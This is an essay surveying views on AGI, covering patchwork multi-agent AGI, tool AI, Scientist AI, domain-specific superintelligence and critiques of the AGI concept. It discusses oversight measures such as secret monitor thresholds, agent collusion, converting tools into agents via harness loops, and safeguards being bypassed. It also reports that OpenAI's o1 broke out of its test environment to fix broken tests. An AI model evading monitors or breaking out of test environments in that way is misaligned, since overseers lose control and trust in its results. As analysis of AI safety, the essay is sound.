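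In 2019 he had argued that packing many abilities into one agent would be more complicated than building services. He later wrote that language models had weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents also looked easier to develop than he had thought, and he now considered it likely that people would build them. But he still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer a powerful single agent to an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones.

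Drexler's recommendation has held up better than his prediction. Customers mostly buy AI as services, as he expected, but single models became generally competent before anyone had achieved general competence by combining specialised systems. Critics who expected integration to be cheaper were largely right about training. Their argument applies less to running costs, because a company that has paid once for general training may still prefer to run a smaller, cheaper system for each job.

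### Patchwork AGI

Running costs are central to a newer version of the idea, which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI, and call this possibility patchwork AGI. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and think a group of agents might meet that standard before any single agent does, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone.

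A group of specialised agents could work like a firm, with a coordinating agent that assigns the work, or like a market, in which agents buy and sell skills and nobody is in charge. In both cases, an agent that receives a task can do it, pass it to a more skilled agent, or divide it and delegate the parts. Choosing which agent to send a task to is called routing.

Tomašev and colleagues use a financial report as an example:

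- Agent A takes the request and plans the work.
- Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
- Agent C reads the filings and extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
- Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures.
- Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The network can do financial analysis, and by assumption none of its four agents can do it alone. But that could be because each agent has permission to use only certain tools. If A, B, C and D all run on the same language model, and only B has a search engine and only D can run code, a single agent with both tools might be able to write the whole report. The example would support patchwork AGI more strongly if C could read filings that the model behind A could not.

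Tomašev and colleagues expect specialisation partly because of cost. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. For example, a firm might have 1,000 requests a day, of which 900 are routine. If a frontier model costs 10 cents a request, a small specialised model costs 1 cent, and a router costs a tenth of a cent for each request it sorts, then sending the routine requests to the small model cuts the daily cost from $100 to $20.

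| Price of frontier model | Everything to the frontier model | Routine requests to the small model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $100.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 cents | $20.00 | $12.00 |
| 1.1 cents | $11.00 | $11.10 |

Routing saves four-fifths of the bill at 10 cents, but at 1.1 cents the firm would do slightly better without a router. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models may stay slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fall a long way. Routing would still not save money if sorting the requests and correcting those sent to the wrong model cost more than the difference.

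Agents also need a way to find and instruct each other. Companies have published shared protocols for this, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data and tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol from Google's cloud business. Shared protocols let a firm add a new agent without writing special software for every pair. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents continues to take a lot of work, the network will stay sparse and general capability will come later. If it comes to take almost none, the network could grow too fast for the people responsible for its safety to keep up.

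### Recognising a general network

A laboratory can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork might have no owner, release date or clear boundary. Tomašev and colleagues therefore worry that nobody would notice it straight away. The basic sign they propose is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive abilities. The financial-report network falls short because its new ability is limited to one field.

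They suggest monitoring three things: the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce a new kind of ability, and the pattern of contact between agents. A stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information might be turning into what they call an "intelligence core". But heavy traffic is ambiguous evidence, because two badly designed agents that keep asking each other to clarify an instruction would also exchange a lot of messages.

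A group of specialised agents could become general gradually, as agents accumulate skills, or suddenly. If the agents already have the skills but tasks are not reaching the right ones, a better coordinating program could make all those skills usable at once. Testing the agents individually would give no warning of this, because none of them would have changed.

The hypothesis is harder to state precisely when the network includes people. An AI network that can send any problem to a human expert already has every ability that people have, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that this arguably makes the claim trivial. They distinguish cases by who is in control, and would still call the network patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives and coordinate everything while people only do narrow jobs or physical work. By that test, a company whose managers use AI to draft reports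 does not qualify, but a network that decided to launch a drug and hired chemists for single experiments might.

Even this weaker sense counts work that people do as the network's. It would be more informative to measure how often the agents need a person's help and for what. If they needed help less often as the tasks became more varied, the network itself would be getting more general.

### Societies of specialists

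Tomašev and colleagues mostly describe how specialised systems might together become general without anyone intending it. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) want people to build such a collection deliberately. These Princeton computer scientists object to the electricity and water that giant models consume, and think the models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have written down precise rules and concepts.

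Developers would begin with an explicit map of a field's concepts. In medicine, this might be a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links each drug to the diseases it treats and the proteins it affects. A computer can follow the links to generate practice questions with answers it can check. For example, answering "Which drug for this disease is unsafe to take with that drug?" might require following three links in a row. The developers would then train a small language model on the questions until it outperformed people in that one field. Belova and colleagues call this domain-specific superintelligence.

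A "society" of such models would cover many fields. A small general-purpose model would divide each request among them. It might send parts of a question about a new medicine to a biochemistry model and a legal model, which would reconcile their findings before answering. Only the relevant models would run, so Belova and colleagues expect the society to use far less energy than one giant model, and think some of it could run on a phone. When the law changed, developers could replace only the legal model.

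Belova and colleagues conclude that a single all-purpose AGI would become redundant if societies of specialised models outperformed giant models in every field. It is very uncertain whether they would. The proposal suits subjects whose facts people can write down and check. AlphaGeometry, which combines a learned model with a geometry program to solve olympiad problems, is an existing success of this type. It is less clear what the knowledge graph for managing a hospital ward would contain. The coordinating model is also a weak point. If it fails to detect that a question about a medicine has a legal side, it will not pass the question to the legal model, however good that model is.

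*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends collections of specialists on different grounds. It argues that human expertise is mostly brittle and specific to one domain, so an "archipelago" of AI experts should count as general intelligence too. Denying this would mean excluding most human achievement as well. The comparison is a useful objection to definitions that require more of machines than of people. But a chess grandmaster can usually learn the rules of go in an afternoon, and a chess engine can't. An archipelago needs something like Drexler's development service to do the same.

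*Position* (2026) notes that there was still no concrete proof that systems of agents were better overall than a single large model, and offers derivations to fill the gap. The derivations start with a router that picks one specialist, then extend to networks in which each agent's output feeds later agents. Any such result depends on assumptions about how well the router chooses and how much overhead passing work between agents adds, and experiments have to measure both.

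### Three kinds of "many"

People who say that AI will consist of many systems may have quite different arrangements in mind.

| What there are many of | Example | Source of variety | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules in one product | A self-driving car's software for vision, planning and steering | One maker designs each part for its job | It does little that its maker did not plan |
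| Copies of one model | Twenty agents repairing different parts of a program | Instructions, tools and notes | All copies share the model's gaps |
| Systems from different makers | A traveller's agent bargaining with an airline's agent | Separate training, data and owners | Nobody is responsible for the whole |

The financial-report network could be any of these. A software company might sell A, B, C and D as parts of one product. A bank might run four copies of one model and give each a different tool. Or agent A might find C and D on a market and pay two other companies for their work.

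Many copies of a model can achieve more than a single copy, because they work in parallel and can check each other. They may also coordinate better than people do, since they can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can deal with all of them directly. But if the model cannot understand a certain kind of diagram, a thousand copies will probably not understand it either. Amodei's "country of geniuses" consists of copies, each of which is already general. The patchwork hypothesis is true in an interesting sense only if the agents make up for one another's missing abilities.

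So far the evidence from 2026 is mostly about modules and copies. *Position* cites Manus, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as early examples of what agentic systems can do. One company designs and sells each of them, and Codex and Claude Code owe most of their breadth to a general language model. They are good evidence that a harness, tools and delegation add to what a model can do alone, but poor evidence that limited systems from independent makers can become general together.

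The shared protocols make such a network possible, and businesses use agents with different tools and specialities. But Tomašev and colleagues say their safety framework is for a future large-scale network, not today's agents. Belova and colleagues describe the single giant model as the industry's dominant approach, so they call theirs an alternative. Experiments have begun to address the separate question of whether teams of agents beat single agents at equal cost.

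### Governing the interactions

If general capability can belong to a network, testing each model separately is not enough. Three agents that each pass a safety test could together run a fraud, with one collecting people's addresses, another writing persuasive letters and a third sending them. It may also be hard to say whose agent was at fault when something goes wrong.

Drexler saw a safety advantage in dividing up the work. If services communicate through defined channels, people can inspect what passes between them, even if nobody understands how each one works inside. People can also limit what a service knows, or have competing services criticise each other's proposals.

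How much systems gain from checking each other's work depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only one error in a thousand gets past all three, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, up to a hundred in a thousand could. A network of agents from many companies may also share blind spots if the companies all adapted the same underlying model.

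Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection. The first is the design of the market in which agents trade. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and for risky jobs it would leave a deposit that it would lose if it caused harm. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous. Prices could also discourage harm. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would make everyone's searches worse, so it would pay more than one that added something new.

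The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting malicious instructions and stopping when an authorised person tells them to. This is close to ordinary work on aligning a single system, which the network still needs. In the third layer, automated monitors and independent human overseers watch for collusion and sudden jumps in ability. They would keep some of their thresholds secret, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. The fourth layer consists of liability law, insurance and international standards. Tomašev and colleagues compare liability for a group of agents to company law, under which a firm can be held responsible before anyone decides which employee was to blame.

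Agents can sometimes coordinate in harmful ways without sending messages that could be intercepted. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market. Safety checks also cost money, so agents that undergo fewer checks could be sold for less than safer ones, unless customers pay extra for certified agents.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions more easily than they can interpret the inside of a model. This holds only if the agents trade where regulators can watch. They propose a market kept apart from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with every connection to them monitored. But agents need such connections to do useful work in the real world, and each one is also a way for harm to spread beyond the market.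 A company that found the controlled market slow or expensive would have a reason to run its agents outside it, and a patchwork that formed there would escape most of these protections.

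## The view that the benefits do not require AGI

Drexler, who advises developers to build bounded services, is one of several writers who argue that people can get nearly all the cures, scientific discoveries and productivity gains they hope for from AI without AGI. Some of these writers would have developers give up autonomy and keep generality, while others would confine each system to one field.

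### Tool AI

The idea of "tool AI" became widely known through Karnofsky (2012), a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group later renamed MIRI. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can accept, change or ignore that route. Because the program isn't designed to maximise anything in the world, deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

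Karnofsky reduced the difference to two short sets of instructions:

- **Tool:** Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. Then explain the calculation to the user.
- **Agent:** Calculate which action would maximise that quantity, given the existing data. Then carry out the action.

He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so he expected AGI to work as a tool by default. If a tool lacked data, it could show its users what to collect and why. If developers used it to improve itself, they could stop after a set number of rounds and would have a better tool. He was describing an AGI in "tool mode", which has no limit on breadth or skill and leaves out only the final step.

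### Three properties together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reads the letters of AGI as these three properties, and by intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks. Full AGI would match or exceed the best human experts on all three. Aguirre considers systems that are high in only one property the least problematic. His examples are an auction-bidding program (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and DeepMind's go program AlphaGo (intelligence). In his view, systems with two of the properties are more useful and need more careful management.

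His "Tool AI" is therefore a broader category than Karnofsky's, since it includes narrow systems that act by themselves. He claims it can provide almost everything people want from AI, because the world already has millions of experts and good tools would make them far more productive. Some of the best scientific systems are also small. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. A developer could also build a system in between, by splitting a training budget evenly between general pretraining and one field, to get superhuman skill in that field supported by near-human general understanding.

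Aguirre would also let people combine tools into larger systems, provided they can follow what the parts are doing. He accepts that the whole could be both highly general and highly capable, much like patchwork AGI. He would permit such a system only because humans control it. If its operators began approving its decisions without reading them, it would in practice have all three properties, even though its components had not changed.

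### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a more detailed design. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing). They think an AI needs all three to escape human control, so they propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals and almost no affordances. It would keep its general intelligence but output only probabilities.

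The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what caused the observed data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

X is the question, Y a possible answer, D the data and T a theory. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data and less if it takes longer to state. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit in a theory's length halves its starting weight.

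Suppose two theories could explain how a new compound behaves in the body. One has a weight of 0.7 and predicts a 5% chance of liver damage, and the other has a weight of 0.3 and predicts a 60% chance. The weighted average is (0.7 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.6), or about 22%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 5%, and somebody might give the compound to patients because of that.

Bengio and colleagues also propose that the system treat "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as separate statements, so that it would not simply repeat what people say. It would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask for a forecast on the assumption that nobody will ever see it, which would prevent the system from choosing a self-fulfilling forecast. This was still a research plan in 2025. Researchers had tried the underlying methods only on fairly short theories in single fields,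 and nobody had shown that they work at the scale of a frontier model.

### Humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, proposes limiting breadth instead. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes a series of systems, each far better than people in one domain and with real restrictions on its autonomy. He says this approach could bring "almost all the benefits of AI" without the most extreme risks. He uses "superintelligence" in the domain-specific sense. Fortune (2025) called the "humanist" label a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. Suleyman rejects talk of a race to AGI, but Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), read the announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in that race.

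His main evidence is a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of the case puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, while doctors solved about 20% at best. The result is striking, but each puzzle has a known answer and somebody has already written up the facts. Treating patients also involves examining them and deciding what to do if they refuse the obvious treatment. Moreover, MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", a program that directs other models, and those models need not be narrow even though its own job is.

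According to a Reuters report relayed by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*, Suleyman saw a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence within two to three years, so the forecast can be checked by about 2028. He also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, work and get things done. This example fits the proposal less well, because it is hard to see how such a companion could be limited to one domain.

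| Proposal | What developers give up | What they keep | Benefits that supporters expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-mode AGI (Karnofsky) | Carrying out the chosen action | Full generality and skill | Expert advice on almost anything, including AI safety |
| Tool AI (Aguirre) | High autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system | Any two of them, with care | Medicine, science, education, much of the gain in productivity |
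| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Goals and nearly all ability to act | Generality and skill | Faster research, and a check on other AI systems |
| Humanist superintelligence (Suleyman) | Breadth, and much autonomy | Superhuman skill in one domain | Diagnosis, clean energy, personal companions |

Whether these proposals avoid AGI depends on how it is defined. The definition in OpenAI's Charter requires "highly autonomous systems", which rules out a Scientist AI. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so a Scientist AI that worked as planned could rank very high on their grid. For the Scientist AI proposal and Karnofsky's, it would be more accurate to say that the benefits do not require autonomous AGI.

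### One case: a new drug

Drug discovery is a useful test because supporters and critics both mention it. The work runs roughly as follows.

| Step | What a specialised predictor can supply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target in the body | Protein structures, links between genes and disease | Judging whether changing the target would help patients |
| Design a molecule | Scores for how well each candidate binds and how toxic it may be | Making the candidates, measuring them, choosing between trade-offs |
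| Test it in cells and animals | Forecasts of harmful doses | Laboratory work, and deciding when it is safe to try the drug on people |
| Test it in people | Estimates of who will respond | Recruiting and treating patients, waiting, dealing with surprises |
| Seek approval | Warnings about odd patterns in the data | Weighing benefit against harm |

A specialised predictor helps most with designing the molecule, while a Scientist AI would also help choose the target. It would work with several theories of the disease at once and propose the experiment most likely to distinguish between them. People would then run the experiment and add the result to the data. Bengio and colleagues think narrow versions of Scientist AI may be enough for now, because most research stays within one field. Where a problem needs a broader approach, they suggest training the narrow system on the output of a general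 one.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: three to choose the target and design the molecule, one for laboratory and animal tests, and six for human trials and approval. If specialised tools cut the first three years to one, the total falls to eight. An AGI that did the same work instantly would bring it down to seven. Neither speeds up the tests, trials or approval, so the specialised tools save two of the three years that an AGI would.

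A better understanding of disease could also reduce the number of failed trials. If it raised the share of drugs that succeed in human trials from, say, one in ten to one in five, each successful drug would need half as many trials, which would probably be worth far more than saving a year. The case that the benefits do not require AGI therefore depends largely on who or what can choose better drug targets. Narrow tools may be enough if that takes knowledge of one field, but connecting findings from many fields would need a general system, though not necessarily an autonomous one.

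### Would agents beat tools?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools, partly for economic reasons. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. A rival that removes the supervisor can go much faster. This argument is strong for trading but weak for drug trials, where a week of human review adds little to a process that takes years.

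Human supervisors may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. If the same happened in medicine, Aguirre's plan to give experts better tools would at some point produce worse decisions than leaving the experts out. This shift would be harder to notice than in chess, where a game has an agreed winner within hours, because doctors and patients may disagree about what counts as a good result.

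Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest harmful dose of a compound on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Testing doses at random could take around a thousand tests, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes about ten. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose only to answer questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as any tool.

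A Scientist AI could also get much of this advantage by recommending the next dose for a person to test. That would be too slow for a robot that learns to grip objects through thousands of attempts, but it may be fast enough for most laboratory science. Gwern also uses "agent" very broadly, to include networks that select which parts of their input to focus on, as nearly all language models do. He shows convincingly that such selection improves performance. But Bengio and colleagues want to remove lasting goals about the outside world, and a system can select its data efficiently without such goals.

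Both sides cite AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves of human players and became superhuman only after playing against itself, which Gwern takes as evidence that acting works better than predicting. Bengio and colleagues attribute its success mainly to having the rules of go, which fit in about a page of code, and being able to generate as many practice games as it needed. We have no such rules for the human body, so on either reading AlphaGo is weak evidence about medicine.

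A related reply is that developers may get agents even if they don't want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is a good reason to doubt that developers can keep today's models tool-like just by telling them to behave that way. The argument applies less to a Scientist AI, whose designers try to prevent this drive by not rewarding the system for results in the world.

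### Turning answers into actions

Somebody can turn a tool into an agent. Karnofsky's two sets of instructions differ only in the last step, so replacing one with the other may take very little work. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this to a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and including the results in the next question. A harness can automate this loop.

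Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the Scientist AI check every question and answer, and block those with too high a probability of harm. This could work well for a company that wants to prevent misuse, but anyone who steals the model can run it without the second copy. They acknowledge that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties. Aguirre also admits that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. He suggests building models that plan badly or avoid questions about what to do, but such a model would be little help in planning a clinical trial.

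Limiting breadth gives better protection here, because a protein predictor in the same loop would still produce only protein structures. However, the predictor can do much less, and the protection is incomplete, because a general agent built by someone else could use it as a tool.

Competition is a problem for all four proposals. Suleyman concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and calls for companies and governments to coordinate. Karnofsky thought the right response was to use security to stop people who might launch a dangerous agent in a race for power. Under Aguirre's plan, which is the most specific, governments would put hard limits on the computing used to train and run AI. He thinks they could enforce these limits because only a few companies make the necessary chips. Developers of systems high in all three of his properties would be strictly liable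 for any harm, while safer designs would get lighter treatment. He expects the limits to become harder to maintain as chips and algorithms improve.

Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AIs to check the actions of other people's agents. They accept that the world might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a dangerous one, and they would want a Scientist AI to help researchers find out whether a safe one is possible. In that case, their non-agentic system would be a step toward agents rather than a permanent substitute for them. None of these answers includes a claim that tools would outcompete agents in an open market, so these proposals, like Drexler's, would probably need laws or agreements to support them.

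### Benefits that tools may not provide

Some tasks are less narrow than they look. Aguirre points out that driving is nominally one task, but doing it safely requires extensive knowledge of the world. This is a problem mainly for Microsoft's proposal, since the others don't limit the subjects a system's knowledge can cover.

The loss from giving up autonomy is different, because much of the productivity people expect from AI comes from having it do their work for them. Gwern's example is that people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about the route. Similarly, a tool can tell a small firm how to do its accounts, but someone still has to do them. Aguirre's proposal deals with some of these cases by allowing narrow autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, but it helps less with a broad job like managing a hospital. The case for doing without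 AGI is therefore stronger for cures and discoveries, where the benefit is mostly knowledge, than for replacing labour.

Aguirre also admits that curing every disease would take longer without AGI, and calls this delay "a real cost". He argues that humanity can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, while a catastrophe might be permanent. That is true of humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help people who die before the slower cure arrives. How much delay is acceptable depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much sooner AGI would produce the cures. In the example of the ten-year drug, AGI saved one extra year, plus whatever it would add by choosing better targets.

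## The view that AGI is the wrong concept

Some critics dispute that AGI refers to something people could build, which supporters and opponents of AGI both assume. They argue that the concept is incoherent because nothing, including the human mind, has the generality that the name implies. Critics from psychology object that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers could separate from a body and a society and put into a machine. Others think AGI could be defined well enough but is a poor goal for research and a poor milestone for planning. Any of these criticisms could be right even if the others are wrong.

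### Human ability as a specialisation

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, has objected to the term "AGI" for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces part of a talk in Paris in which he called it a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and others (2026), expands this remark into a full argument.

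Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to people and chess feels hard, but chess is the easier of the two for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet programs that are no longer difficult to write play far better than he does. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They grant that people adapt remarkably well, but only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for.

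They then require any definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and find that the well-known ones fail.

| Definition | Alleged fault | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Not feasible: no finite system can do well in every computable environment | It ranks agents and has no pass mark, so nobody has to reach the maximum |
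| Morris and colleagues' levels | Not feasible: it demands high performance on a vast range of tasks | It asks for a given level on most tasks in a list, and the list can be finite |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Not consistent: matching a well-educated adult is not generality | The target is clear even if the name is wrong |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not assessable: the set of tasks to test keeps growing | Fixing a date for the list of jobs would solve much of this |

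The complaint about consistency is mostly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. Researchers who take people as the model of generality may aim only to copy them and neglect valuable tasks that people do badly. AlphaFold supports this point, since it predicts protein structures better than any biologist could by eye.

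Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to do any human task better than people can, as well as useful tasks that people cannot do. It wouldn't need to have all these skills already, and researchers would measure it by how fast it learns new ones.

This proposal differs less from AGI than it sounds. A machine that could learn to beat people at every human task would satisfy Wang and Goertzel's description of general intelligence, and many people would call it superintelligent. The proposal also has its own measurement problem. Suppose one system learns accounting in an hour and nursing in a hundred hours, while another needs twenty hours for each. Which system is more adaptable depends on how much each skill matters. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined "utility" and leave that to others, but any overall score for SAI would need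 a definition.

They also recommend building it from a variety of specialised modules rather than one dominant design, and using "world models", which predict the consequences of actions so that a system can plan. They think the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, because a specialist will do each job better. But they accept that a single system might match the specialists if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself. A customer could then buy one machine that did both, and would have little reason to care how it worked inside.

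### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Critics of generality often cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) states a related result for learning, which is that all learning methods have the same expected error when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counting equally. A method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on the rest.

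Suppose, for example, that a learner sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences, from 000 to 111. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the rule "switch" is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, each rule is right half the time, and so is any other rule.

Now suppose that 000 and 111 each turn up 35% of the time and each of the other six sequences 5%. "Repeat" is then right 80% of the time and "switch" 20%. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because the sequences are not equally likely.

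Real problems are more like this second case. Objects mostly stay where people put them, diseases have causes, and the grammar of a language does not change between sentences. A learner that relies on such regularities can do well on a very wide range of real tasks, and does worse than other methods only on patternless problems that hardly anyone wants solved. The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, which no major definition of AGI requires. Even Legg and Hutter's measure, which includes every computable environment, gives the simpler ones more weight.

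Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be decisive if a system had to learn every task separately, but a person who learns to read can use that skill in thousands of jobs without relearning it. Their better evidence is "negative transfer", in which two tasks compete for the same part of a network and training on one harms performance on the other. How often this harm outweighs the benefit of shared skills has to be measured and cannot be derived from the theorem.

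### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported.

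Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns. But he argued that the underlying design of brains and today's large AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both as approximate versions of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is certainly true. For example, most rules that turn the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions into a verdict can't be described much more briefly than by listing the verdict for every combination of answers. That list would have about 10³⁰ entries, too many for any brain or computer to store. But it is odd to count this against human generality,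 because nobody needs those rules, and the rules that doctors and engineers use have short descriptions.

The Turing-machine argument is also weak, because being able to run any program does not mean being able to find the right one. A laptop with enough added memory is also a universal computer, but it is not intelligent without software.

Hassabis's reply about chess was more persuasive. LeCun had said that people are terrible at the game because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people adapt only within the range evolution prepared them for. LeCun's side could reply that aircraft design draws on evolved skills such as planning and spatial reasoning. But if those skills extend to aircraft design, people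 are "specialised" only in the sense that their abilities are finite.

The two men disagree more about the term "AGI" than about the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that both said, in separate remarks at Davos in January, that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

### General relative to what?

Majumdar tries to make the charge that AGI is incoherent more precise. In his framework, a claim that a system is an AGI has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and how much computing, memory, time and practice the system may use. The system then has to meet nine conditions, including succeeding on a large share of the tasks, learning new ones quickly, benefiting from earlier experience, combining skills, and coping with small changes.

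His first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. To prove it, he imagines two worlds, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. If the pass mark lies between the two scores, the system passes in the first world and fails in the second. But this applies the term "AGI" in a world with a single task, where a chess engine could meet the condition for breadth. He also skips some of his own conditions in the proof. For example, the condition about earlier experience compares a system that has practised with one that has not, and a pass mark for performance does not guarantee any difference between them.

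Majumdar next argues that the AGI label is fragile because arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can remove it. This claim is stronger than his mathematics supports. Suppose an AGI has to succeed at 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds at 98%. The system would lose the label only if at least 3% of the total weight moved onto tasks it cannot do. A system that barely passes could lose the label after a very small change, but this is true of any pass mark.

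He also argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. Similar results hold for many properties of software, including whether a program will ever stop. Engineers still learn a lot by testing particular programs, so this result limits how certain we can be that an agent is an AGI without making the concept meaningless.

The useful part of Majumdar's argument is his demand that definitions of AGI specify the tasks. A car can be reliable in a city and useless in a desert, but buyers can still judge its reliability if they specify where they will drive. Karnofsky similarly limits his condition about jobs and wages to the jobs that existed in 2016. Majumdar's own definition is coherent once somebody fills in the details, so his objection is to people who leave them out.

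### Minds, bodies and other people

A system could succeed at every task on such a list without having what psychologists would recognise as one general faculty. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that AI researchers wrongly picture intelligence as something pure that could exist apart from the rest of a person. Human thinking is closely tied to a person's body, emotions, goals and culture, and she sees no good evidence that intelligence could be separated from them. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she describes the term "AGI" as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. She thinks later definitions lost their connection with the physical world.

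Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, doubts that intelligence is one quantity. Young children are good at exploring, trying unlikely ideas and noticing things that adults ignore, but they are very bad at carrying out plans. Adults are better at using what they know, partly because they explore less. If these abilities trade off, the question of whether a four-year-old or an adult has more "general intelligence" has no good answer. Gopnik also emphasises how much people learn from those around them, and she compares language models to writing and libraries, which pass on what others have discovered. Hanson made a related argument against Yudkowsky, attributing human success mainly to culture.

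The g factor is some evidence against this view, but it describes differences between people and doesn't show that a machine's abilities would follow the same pattern. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term storage, which suggests that its abilities don't.

Language models are a problem for a strong version of Mitchell's view, because they write working programs and answer legal questions without having bodies. A defender can reply that the models learned from text written by people who did have bodies, so they use the results of human experience. That may well be right, but it means a developer can get a good deal of human competence without recreating the experience that produced it. Mitchell's and Gopnik's doubts apply more strongly to work such as nursing or teaching small children, where much of the skill involves handling objects and people and never gets written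 down.

AGI can also be defined without treating intelligence as a single quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues measure ten abilities separately, and the Charter defines AGI by the work a system can do. The psychological criticism is a stronger objection to the inference people draw from such scores, that a machine that outperforms humans on the tested abilities will outperform them on everything else.

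### A milestone with no consequences

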